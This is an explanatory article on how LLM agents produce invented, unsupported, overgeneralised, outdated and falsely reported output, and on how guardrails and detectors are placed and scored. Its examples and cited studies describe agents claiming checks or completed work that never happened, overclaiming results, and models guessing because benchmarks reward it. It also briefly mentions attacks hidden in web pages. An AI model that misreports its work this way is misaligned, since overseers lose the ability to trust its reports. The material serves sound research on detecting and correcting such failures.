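# Hallucinated, unsupported, overgeneralised and outdated output from LLM agents, and how reliably automated checks detect it

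## Agents, claims, evidence and guardrails

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. An LLM agent is an LLM carrying out a task that takes several steps. The model selects the next step, calls a tool (such as a web search, a database query or a booking system), processes the output, and repeats this until it writes up a result for the user.

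Most readers see only that last write-up, and its fluent prose makes faults hard to notice. It can contain invented facts, claims unsupported by its sources, conclusions broader than the evidence, outdated statements, and false accounts of what the agent did. "Hallucination" generally means output stated as fact without adequate support, but studies define it differently, which matters a good deal when comparing their numbers. Nobody can reread every source behind every write-up, so developers put automated checks around agents. Many of these checks are themselves language models. How reliable such a check is depends first on what it compares with what.

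### One run, from request to report

Suppose a teacher asks an agent whether the fictional Harbour Museum admits school groups free on Mondays, and tells it to book a visit for 20 pupils on Monday 12 October. The model first writes out its reasoning, which is to look up the admission rules and then use the booking tool. It searches the web and retrieves the museum's visitor page, which lists free Monday entry for school groups from the city and an opening time of 9 a.m. It then sends the date and the number of pupils to the booking tool, which returns the message "request received, awaiting confirmation". Finally, it reports to the teacher that school groups enter free on Mondays, that the museum opens at 9 a.m. and dates from 1911, and that the agent has booked the visit.

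*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop formally. At step t the agent has a belief state bₜ, its running picture of the task and its surroundings. It uses bₜ and the goal g to form a plan, pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g), and turns the plan into an action, aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ), typically a tool call. The environment changes, and the agent receives an observation oₜ₊₁, updates its memory, and then updates its belief state to bₜ₊₁. In this model the agent can observe the environment but never has direct access to its true state, so the belief state can become wrong at any point in the loop. In the teacher's case, the booking system holds a pending request while the agent reports a finished booking.

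A trajectory is the full record of a run, made up of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a sequence of units, each with a thought, an action and an observation. Engineers also call it a trace or a transcript, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, uses the three words as synonyms.

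A claim is one checkable statement. The museum report contains at least four, but a run includes claims well before the report is written. The plan may rest on an assumption. The arguments of a tool call imply claims, here that 12 October is the right day, and the visitor page contains claims written by someone else. An early false claim can lead to a wrong answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent misidentified three regions labelled X, Y and Z in its first step, passed the mistake as parameters to a Python tool, and ended with a wrong answer. A check that only compared the answer with the tool's output could well have passed it, since a tool can compute correctly from bad inputs.

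Splitting a text into claims takes some judgment. "It opens at 9 a.m. and dates from 1911" contains two claims, and a checker can't verify either until someone replaces "it" with the museum's name. In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out that these decisions determine which units a checker verifies and the denominator of its score. Two checkers that split the same report differently can therefore give it different scores even if they agree about every fact in it.

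### Evidence, and what a claim's relation to it can be

Evidence is whatever one checks a claim against, and there is usually more than one option. Belikova and Rykov distinguish between a source that comes with the task (such as a document to summarise), material the system retrieved itself, and knowledge about the world as of a stated date. An agent's trajectory is a further kind of evidence. The claim that the agent has booked the visit, for example, should be checked against the booking tool's reply, because the visitor page cannot confirm it.

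Even that reply is only indirect evidence. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has made a reservation, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A checker that can query the database has better evidence than any transcript provides.

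A given body of evidence can support a claim, contradict it, or leave it undetermined. The teacher's trajectory, taken as the evidence, supports the opening time of 9 a.m. It contradicts the claim about the booking, because the tool's reply shows that the request is still awaiting confirmation. It leaves the date of 1911 undetermined, because nothing the agent read mentions the museum's age. The claim that school groups enter free is harder to classify, because the page supports it for schools in the city but leaves it undetermined for all others.

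The relation depends on both the claim and the evidence. Adding a town history that gives 1911 as the founding date would make that date supported without any change to the report. Not every test distinguishes all three relations. Belikova and Rykov note that FActScore, a method that scores text fact by fact, has only the labels "supported" and "unsupported", while ANAH, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases), labels contradictory and unverifiable statements separately. With only two labels, an unmentioned founding date and a contradicted one count as the same error.

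Faithfulness is agreement between a claim and the source, instructions or records that the agent had to work from. Factuality is agreement between the claim and the world, whatever the source contains. Usage varies somewhat: Lin and colleagues describe unfaithful output more narrowly, as output that deviates from the user's original input. The two properties come apart in both directions, and the museum report can show each:

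- **True but unsupported.** The museum really did open in 1911. The model reproduced the date from its training, and no page in the trajectory gives it. The claim is factual and, measured against the trajectory, unfaithful.
- **Supported but false.** The visitor page gives 9 a.m., but last month the museum moved its opening to 10 and nobody updated the page. The claim is faithful and not factual.

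A checker that has only the visitor page will flag the true date and pass the false opening time, and both results are correct as comparisons with that page. The teacher who arrives with 20 pupils at nine will care about factuality, while an editor who needs a source for every sentence will care about faithfulness. Neither can tell from a single score for "hallucination" which property a checker measured.

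*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording agent runs, distinguishes what influenced an output from what supports it, which matters when a trajectory is used as evidence. A tool result can sway a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The survey also sorts the links in a trajectory by where they come from. The software that runs the agent can log directly that a call took place and what it returned. A person or a model must then judge whether the returned text supports a given sentence. The weakest links are the agent's own declarations, such as a citation it attaches to a sentence or a reason it gives for an action.

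A written rationale, the last of these, deserves some suspicion because it looks like a record of the model's computation. Wang and colleagues treat it as one more text that the model produced, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or leave out a memory it acted on. So if the trajectory contains the sentence "I checked the admission rules", that sentence is a claim, and the logged search is the evidence for it.

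### What a guardrail is and where it can sit

A guardrail is a check around an agent that can pass, block, revise or escalate an output or an action. It has two parts, a detector that scores something or labels it as defective and a rule that determines what happens next. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Each of its checks returns only a yes or no on whether there is a violation, with a reason, and a separate policy maps violations to responses. The distinction matters because most published accuracy figures describe the detector alone.

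A guardrail could sit in four places in the teacher's run. A guardrail on the plan can test whether the intended steps fit the request before any tool runs. One placed before a tool call can compare the arguments with what the teacher asked for (20 pupils, 12 October). Safety checks use both of these positions in practice. *StepGuard* (2026) contrasts Safiron, which evaluates complete plans, with TS-Guard, which assesses individual candidate tool calls. A guardrail on the tool result checks it before the model uses it, and could in principle catch a visitor page that is years old. One on the final answer can compare the finished sentences with everything that preceded them. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails library, lists fact checking at this last position and the filtering of retrieved documents at an earlier one.

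When a check runs determines what evidence it has, how much overhead it adds and what it can still prevent. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) places its guardrail just before the final reply, in part because checking every tool call would add substantial overhead. The guardrail judges the reply together with the tool calls and observations that produced it, which is the most complete evidence available during a run. At that point it could correct the sentence about the booking, but it could not stop the request to the museum, which has already been sent.

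Systems differ in what they do after a check flags a problem. Kachuee and colleagues provide four decisions: allow; reflect, which sends feedback to the agent without stopping it; confirm, which pauses until the user approves; and block. When several checks disagree about the same event, the most restrictive decision applies. Their experiments measured resistance to attacks, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and not how well the detectors would catch an unsupported claim. The toolkit that OpenAI's *Guardrails* documents has similar options for checks on a tool call. A check can let the call through, skip it and return a message, replace its result, or halt the run.

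*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail of this kind on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. The guardrail intercepts each proposed tool call, along with the current plan and the arguments, and either passes the call, blocks it, or returns corrective feedback, such as that a required user ID is missing. After feedback, the agent revises its plan and tries again. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human, providing the full history. The guardrail recovered 19.9% of failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

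About four in five failures remained, though the check did very little harm to runs that were going well. The researchers designed their three checks around failures they had often observed in agents, which may have inflated the recovery figure. All three checks concern tool use (invalid arguments, skipped tools, and redundant or irrelevant calls), so a guardrail that catches every malformed booking request can still miss a report that misstates the admission rules.

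Guardrails can also leave gaps when several agents share a job. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, output guardrails in its toolkit run only for the agent that produces the final output, and input guardrails only for the first agent in the chain. If one agent researches and another writes, the researcher's summary reaches the writer without an output check unless the developer adds one. By default, the toolkit runs input guardrails at the same time as the model to save time, so tools may already have run when a guardrail detects a problem.

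### How studies score a detector

Suppose people have checked 100 claims by hand and found 20 defective and 80 sound. A detector then labels the same claims, with these invented results:

| | Defective claims | Sound claims | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector flags | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Detector passes | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose 20 of 100 claims are defective, and a detector flags 25 claims, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 15 of 25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of defective claims that it flags, is 15 of 20, or 0.75. A detector can improve one at the expense of the other. If it flagged all 100 claims, its recall would be perfect, but its precision would fall to 0.20, which is the base rate, or the share of all claims that are defective.

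F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low. Here the F1 for finding defective claims is 0.67. F1 can also be computed for recognising sound claims, where precision is 70 of 75, recall is 70 of 80 and F1 is 0.90. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.78, and gives both classes equal weight however rare the defects are. A study's F1 is hard to interpret without knowing which class it treats as the target, since the same detector scores 0.67 or 0.90 on the same claims.

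Detection scores also depend on the unit being labelled. Some benchmarks label whole responses, others single claims, and others the exact stretch of text that is wrong. Belikova and Rykov scored the same prediction against annotations by character, word, entity and sentence, using the usual metric for each, and got scores from 0.27 to 1.00.

Many detectors score each claim, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a claim is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen defective claim higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, but it records only flags, so it does not show which claim scored higher when both or neither were flagged.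 Treating those pairs as ties gives an AUROC of 0.81, but the value calculated from the underlying scores could be higher or lower.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). The detector and the human checkers agree on 85 of the 100 claims. Two labellers who flagged 25% and 20% of claims at random would agree on 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65 of them, so kappa is 0.20 / 0.35, or 0.57. A detector that never flagged anything would agree with the humans on 80 claims and have a kappa of zero. Researchers also compute kappa between two human annotators to learn how clear the task is. Raw agreement is harder to interpret. Naik and colleagues found that an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's output, matched human annotations in 56 of 60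 sampled cases (93.3%), but how impressive that is depends on how many of the 60 were failures.

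## How the failures are defined and told apart

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as a hallucination. The word came into use in machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the input sentence. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how its meaning then changed. In summarisation, it came to mean any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once models were answering questions without a document, many researchers used it for fluent but factually wrong text.

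### Rival definitions of hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of error. A misspelt greeting is an error but not a hallucination, while a wrong count of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" is both. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same paper, uses nearly the same definition and counts abstentions separately. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a similar dictionary definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response". This definition can be applied without a source document, but only by someone who knows the truth. It also excludes every true statement, however the model produced it, so the Harbour Museum's real founding date would not count as a hallucination even though no page the agent read mentions it.

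Kalai and colleagues mention that hallucination is also commonly defined as output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The difference hardly matters in their mathematics, because they assume error-free training data, in which no falsehood can be grounded. Real training data contain errors and go out of date, so the two definitions can classify the same output differently.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and treats factuality as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and after the 2024 Paris Games someone asks it where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If it answers Tokyo, the answer is wrong but matches its training data, so the paper does not count it as a hallucination. In another of the paper's examples, a document places the 2024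 Games on Mars and a user asks where the document says they were held. If the model answers Paris, the paper counts this as a hallucination because the answer, though true, contradicts the document.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) gives the main argument for this separation, which is that a factuality check needs an outside authority on what is true, whereas a hallucination check needs only the evidence the model was supposed to use. When that evidence is the model's training data, few people outside the developer can inspect it. Bang and colleagues work around this by building questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about things that do not exist.

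*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) defines hallucination more broadly, with two branches, factuality hallucinations and faithfulness hallucinations. Together they cover output that conflicts with real-world facts, the user's instructions or the supplied context. The table applies the wording of the four definitions to cases from *HalluLens* and the museum run.

| Case | Plausible falsehood | Unsupported by the source | Conflict with source, instructions or world | Inconsistent with input or training data |
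|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a non-existent bookshop as real | Yes | No source given | Yes | Yes |
| Naming Tokyo as the latest Olympics, from old training data | Yes | No source given | Yes | No |
| Answering "Paris" when the document says Mars | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giving the museum's true founding date, which the page lacks | No | Yes | No | Depends on the task |
| Repeating a 9 a.m. opening time from a page that is out of date | Yes | No | Yes | No |

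The founding date is marked "depends on the task" because Bang and colleagues count additions to a source as hallucinations when the model has to work from that source, but not when it may draw on its training. No two columns match in every row, so a method that halves the hallucination rate under one definition may reduce it much less under another.

The usual sub-labels, intrinsic and extrinsic, only partly help to tell hallucinations apart. Most authors agree that intrinsic hallucinations contradict the input, but the meaning of "extrinsic" varies more. In summarisation, it describes a statement that cannot be verified from the source, though it may well be true. Kalai and colleagues use it for statements that contradict the training data or external reality, and Bang and colleagues use it only for statements inconsistent with the training data.

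Liu, Gangal and colleagues try to cover all these uses with one definition. In their opening example, a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not. They argue that each evaluation has to specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (what the model can see of it) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two conflict). Each claim can then be labelled true, false or unknown, and an output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its observable claims is false.

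This makes unstated choices explicit, but it doesn't fully cover the older definitions. A claim that the source never mentions would normally be classed as unknown, which the formal rule doesn't treat as a hallucination, although summarisation researchers have long counted such additions as hallucinations. These claims count as false only if the evaluator also stipulates that the source is complete, as the paper does in its own summarisation example.

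The disagreement is wider for agents, because they can take wrong actions as well as write falsehoods. Suppose the museum agent knows that the teacher asked for Monday and requests Tuesday anyway. Liu, Gangal and colleagues would call this a failure to follow instructions rather than a hallucination, since the agent's picture of the world was correct. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts actions that violate the task instructions as hallucinations. *AgentHallu* (Liu and colleagues) counts a run as hallucinated when its final answer is wrong, so a false statement along the way does not count if the answer comes out right.

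### An invented summary with five faults

The following example is invented. A health journalist gives an agent the report of a drug trial and asks for a short summary. It should include the drug's price, the current treatment guideline and the result of checking the trial's entry in a public registry. According to the report, 120 adults at two clinics took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and symptoms improved more on the drug. The agent runs one search, opens a guideline from 2022, and writes:

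1. "The trial enrolled 210 adults."
2. "A month's supply costs 40 euros."
3. "The drug works for patients."
4. "Current guidelines recommend the drug only after two other treatments have failed."
5. "I checked the registry."

The summary has a wrong sample size, an uncited price, a conclusion that goes well beyond the 120 adults studied, and an old guideline. It also reports a check that never took place, as the trajectory contains no call to the registry. Suppose the journalist receives the summary on 7 October 2026, the price really is 40 euros, and the guideline's publisher issued a replacement in March 2026 that recommends the drug as a first treatment.

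Belikova and Rykov write C(x) for the source supplied with a request x, R(x) for the material the system retrieved, and W_t for world knowledge at time t. In this example, C(x) is the trial report and R(x) is the 2022 guideline. Faithfulness to a source is judged against C(x) or R(x), and factuality is judged against W_t.

The price sentence is true but unsupported, like the museum's founding date, because it matches W_t but neither C(x) nor R(x) contains a price. The guideline sentence is supported by R(x) but false, like the museum's opening time, because it contradicts W_t when t is October 2026. It would match W_t if t were 2023, so it became false because W_t changed, not because its wording did.

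The result also depends on whether a checker uses C(x) or R(x). C(x) contradicts the figure of 210, but R(x) does not mention the trial, so a checker that compares the summary only with retrieved pages can't refute that figure. To verify the claim "I checked the registry", a checker needs the trajectory instead, as it did for the museum booking.

### Questions that separate the failures

*AgentRx* (2026) diagnoses failed agent runs with a hand-written checklist of yes/no questions. Some of them rule out a neighbouring category, for example by asking whether a malformed tool call was the main cause. A shorter list is enough for the five sentences, provided that the questions come in this order:

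1. **Which evidence governs the claim?** The request usually settles this. The trial report governs the sample size, and the trajectory governs what the agent did.
2. **Does that evidence support the claim?** If not, it either contradicts the claim or leaves it undetermined.
3. **Does the support cover the claim's full scope?** The people, places, times, conditions and degree of certainty all have to match.
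4. **Does the claim still hold at the date of the answer?** This needs evidence about W_t, since an old page seldom announces that it is old.
5. **If the claim reports an act by the agent, does the trajectory show that act?** Claims of this kind can go straight from the choice of evidence to this question.

| Sentence | Governing evidence | Support? | Full scope? | Still holds? | Act in trajectory? | Failure |
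|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 adults | C(x), the trial report | No, it gives 120 | Not reached | Not reached | Not applicable | Invented fact |
| 40 euros | R(x), retrieved pages | No, no page gives a price | Not reached | Not reached | Not applicable | Unsupported claim |
| Works for patients | C(x), the trial report | In part | No, only 120 adults at two clinics over 12 weeks | Not reached | Not applicable | Overgeneralisation |
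| Current guidelines | R(x), then W_t for the date | Yes | Yes | No, a new version appeared in March 2026 | Not applicable | Outdated claim |
| I checked the registry | Trajectory | See last question | Not applicable | Not applicable | No, it has no registry call | False work report |

The order prevents some easy mistakes. Someone who first checks whether the price is true will pass a sentence that the journalist cannot source. Advice that is seven months out of date will also pass if the only check is whether the guideline sentence has a source.

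Choosing the governing evidence is often the hardest part, and no detector can correct a bad choice. If the journalist had asked only what the trial report says, the price would not belong in the summary. The boundary between an invented fact and an unsupported claim can also depend on evidence that the checker lacks. If the drug were not yet on sale, the price would be an invented fact, but C(x) and R(x) would be the same. Calling the sample size "invented" also does not explain how it arose, since the agent may have swapped two digits.

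*AgentRx* includes the question of whether the agent relied on the claim to choose an action or reach its conclusion. The answer would not change any label in the table, but it would help an editor decide what to fix first. For example, a wrong sample size does less damage in a background sentence than in a calculation.

### Why labels overlap and remedies differ

The questions stop at the first failure, so each sentence gets one label, although most of the sentences fit more than one. The figure of 210 is both invented and unsupported. The claim "I checked the registry" is false and unsupported, but researchers disagree on whether to call it a hallucination. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) treats such overclaims separately because the agent's context already contains the records that refute them.

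Overlap of this kind is common in real runs. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on real scientific requests, judges could attach any of 16 failure tags to a run. They marked overclaiming in 31.4% of assessments, and at least one of overclaiming, fabricated results and fabricated citations in 32.3%, so only 0.9% of assessments had a fabrication tag without the overclaiming tag. An agent that makes up a result has usually also claimed more than it achieved, so the rates for separate tags cannot be added to get a total. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, found more than one type of hallucination in 48.7% of the hallucinated runs they studied.

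Labels are also hard to translate between studies. Belikova and Rykov compared the label sets of many benchmarks and found only many-to-many correspondences. FactCheckBench has a label for evidence that partially supports a claim, which fits "the drug works for patients" quite well. FActScore has only two labels, and neither covers partial support. FaithBench's annotators also judge acceptability and can mark a hallucination as benign.

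It is still worth separating the failures, because the right repair for one may do nothing for another:

- **Sample size.** The agent has to reread C(x) and correct the number.
- **Price.** It needs a search and a citation. Deleting the sentence would also remove the fault, at the cost of a true and useful figure.
- **"The drug works for patients."** More retrieval is unnecessary, since the relevant evidence is already in C(x). The agent should narrow the sentence to the adults, clinics and weeks in the trial.
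- **Guideline.** The agent needs to search for a later version and compare dates.
- **Registry.** The agent must either do the check or withdraw the statement.

When an agent's work report is false, the work itself may need correcting as well as the report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of a project. Rewording the report would not have put the changes in the right copy, where the user needed them.

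General remedies have the same limits. Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining when uncertain reduces a model's hallucinations but adds no knowledge, while retrieval can supply what is missing. Liu, Gangal and colleagues say retrieval changes the model's view of the reference world. They expect it to help most when that world consists of documents, and much less when it is the state of a running program. Even good calibration, meaning confidence that matches accuracy, has a limited effect. In their example, an agent's view of a web page lacks a button that is actually there. Expressing uncertainty lets the agent avoid a false statement, but it still can't complete the form.

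A remedy for one failure can make another worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that giving a model more outside knowledge may encourage it to rely on what it already knows over the text it is given. In the trial summary example, the model could know more about drug prices but be less careful with the sample size in C(x).

### Ways of classifying agent failures

Researchers classify agent failures by the stage of the run at which they occur, by the kind of error, or by how the output relates to the evidence. Each scheme is useful to different people, and the same sentence can get a different label under each.

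Classifying failures by stage mainly helps engineers find the component to repair. Lin and colleagues distinguish hallucinations in reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation and communication between agents. Claiming to have completed a step that never happened falls under execution, and relying on an outdated memory falls under memorisation. *AgentHallu* similarly uses planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use, and *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures in general into reasoning, control flow and action.

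The drawback is that a faulty sentence rarely shows the stage at which the error arose. The figure of 210 could have come from a false premise in the agent's plan, a misreading of the report, or a slip in the final write-up. The journalist needs only the correct number, but an engineer would fix each of these errors differently and needs the trajectory to tell them apart.

Classifying errors by kind is more useful for building tests and deciding what a detector must read. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of error in factual texts: misattribution (moving a fact from one person, organisation or place to another), numerical deviation (such as the wrong sample size) and invented detail. They made the changes themselves, so they knew where each error was. For agent runs, they instead classified errors by stage (planning, tool use and perception).

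Badave and colleagues define their kinds of error formally. Let gₜ be the thought or action at step t, Eₜ the observations from earlier steps, K the task specification and aₜ the agent acting at that step. The symbol ⊨ means "is consistent with", and they require every entity, value and claim on the left to appear in, or follow from, what is on the right. A hallucination then occurs when

gₜ ⊭ Eₜ, or gₜ ⊭ K, or gₜ ⊭ role(aₜ).

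They divide these errors into five types. Factual errors contradict the true data. Referential errors refer to an earlier result that does not exist. Logical errors draw a conclusion that does not follow. Procedural errors skip, reorder or make up a required step, or claim a step that is absent from the trace (e.g. "I checked the registry"). Scope errors are actions or claims outside the agent's assigned role, not overly broad conclusions.

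The types differ in the context a detector needs. According to Badave and colleagues, a detector can identify a factual error from one step, but it needs the history of the run to identify referential and logical errors. For procedural and scope errors, it also needs the prescribed workflow and the agents' roles. A detector that checks one step at a time is therefore unlikely to detect a missing registry check, however good its underlying model is.

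Taken literally, the formula is too strict for annotators to apply sensibly. At the first step there are no earlier observations, so Eₜ is empty, and any factual claim in the agent's first thought would count as a hallucination, even one copied from the user's request.

Classifying failures by their relation to evidence is the most direct guide to building a check, because each label identifies what to compare. The ordered questions above classify failures this way. Zhang and colleagues apply the approach to actions, which can be unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or the current observations. They treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions. Clicking a button that does not exist is a hallucination, but opening the wrong page may only reflect poor knowledge of the site.

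In one of their cases, an agent had to send new passwords to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. It failed to open Mark's chat, and the screen still showed Mike's. The agent assumed it had switched and sent Mark's password to Mike. From the label "unfaithful to observations", a developer can see the need to compare each message with the chat on screen before the agent sends it, but the label does not explain why the agent overlooked what the screen showed.

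## Invented facts and why models guess

Of the five failures in the trial summary, the invented fact has the most developed theory. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They trace such answers first to pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word, and then to the tests developers use to compare models, which reward a guess over "I don't know".

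*Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the mathematical bounds and adds an experiment on four models.

### From judging a statement to writing one

Each plausible text belongs either to V, the set of valid texts, or to E, the set of errors. The argument assumes the best case, in which the training text contains no errors, so the training distribution p gives E zero probability. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

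Now give the model a different job, which is to judge whether a text is valid. Half the test texts come from the training distribution, and half are random errors, each member of E being equally likely. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a text if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Let err_iiv (for "is it valid") be the share of test texts it gets wrong. Then for any model,

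err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between p̂ and p in the total probability they give to the accepted texts.

The proof has two cases. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that text with probability above 1/|E|, while the test contains it with probability 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. If the classifier rejects valid texts, the model must give the rejected texts about the same total probability (within δ) as the training distribution gives those valid texts. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, since there are |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, and the rest goes to errors.

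For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The version of the theorem that covers questions therefore subtracts only 2/364. If the classifier misclassifies 10% of the test examples and δ is zero, at least about 19.5% of the model's answers are wrong.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large. But pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, and the theorem rules out only a model that is calibrated in this sense, cannot tell valid texts from invalid ones, and still makes no errors. Later training can break the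 calibration and teach the model to abstain, which is why Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem relates one error rate to another but doesn't give the size of either. err_iiv is low for spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn. For birthdays, which follow no pattern, the paper derives a number from the training data.

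It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all others. Training examples contain either that answer or "I don't know", and there is only one way to write each fact. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With probability of at least 99%, any learning algorithm then produces a model with

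err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c and the minimum is over all questions.

Facts seen only once in the training data help estimate how many facts are missing from it, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is also about a fifth. Likewise, a high share of facts seen only once (the singleton rate) indicates many questions that the training data never answer. The model can memorise the facts it saw once, so the errors fall on the ones it never saw. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers missing from the data. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were drawn after training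 ended, so no classifier can beat chance on them.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary omits the correction terms, which are large for small datasets. If 20% of facts appear once and δ is zero, the formula gives a minimum hallucination rate of only 7.7% for a million training examples, but 18.9% for a billion. This minimum is also an average over questions as they occur in the training distribution, and users may ask about obscure people much more often.

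Later work by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination, according to the *Nature* paper. Invented references fit this link less well. Published works tend to appear many times in training data, which should make their singleton rate low, yet models have often made up citations. According to the paper, this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. If that is right, the singleton rate alone does not predict where a model will invent things.

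### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Abstaining is never the best response under this grading, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower on its scale than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

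Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with default settings and no stated use of search. The older o4-mini was correct on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was correct on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, although it was wrong more than three times as often. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were right, so its earlier abstentions had mostly avoided wrong answers.

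It is harder to establish whether benchmarks cause models to guess. This is plausible, because developers choose training data, methods and models by their benchmark scores. However, the paper does not report a direct test, which would train one model under each grading rule and compare the results.

### What a wrong answer should cost

The proposed remedy sets a confidence threshold t and states it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability q can expect

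q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) Answering with 60% confidence then has an expected score of −0.6, answering with 75% confidence breaks even, and answering pays only above that. The table shows how the same 80% confidence fares under different thresholds.

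| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, and some national exams do it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues add to this idea by proposing that the question itself state the penalty (an "open rubric") and that mainstream benchmarks adopt this practice, since few people look at separate hallucination tests. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains can score above or below one that rarely does, depending on a penalty that neither was given. When the penalty is stated, the best policy at every threshold is to answer if confidence exceeds t and abstain otherwise.

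In February 2026 they tested how this affects the case for a simple safeguard. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it returned the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The percentages below are calculated, with rounding, from the paper's published scores for questions without a stated rubric.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
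|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

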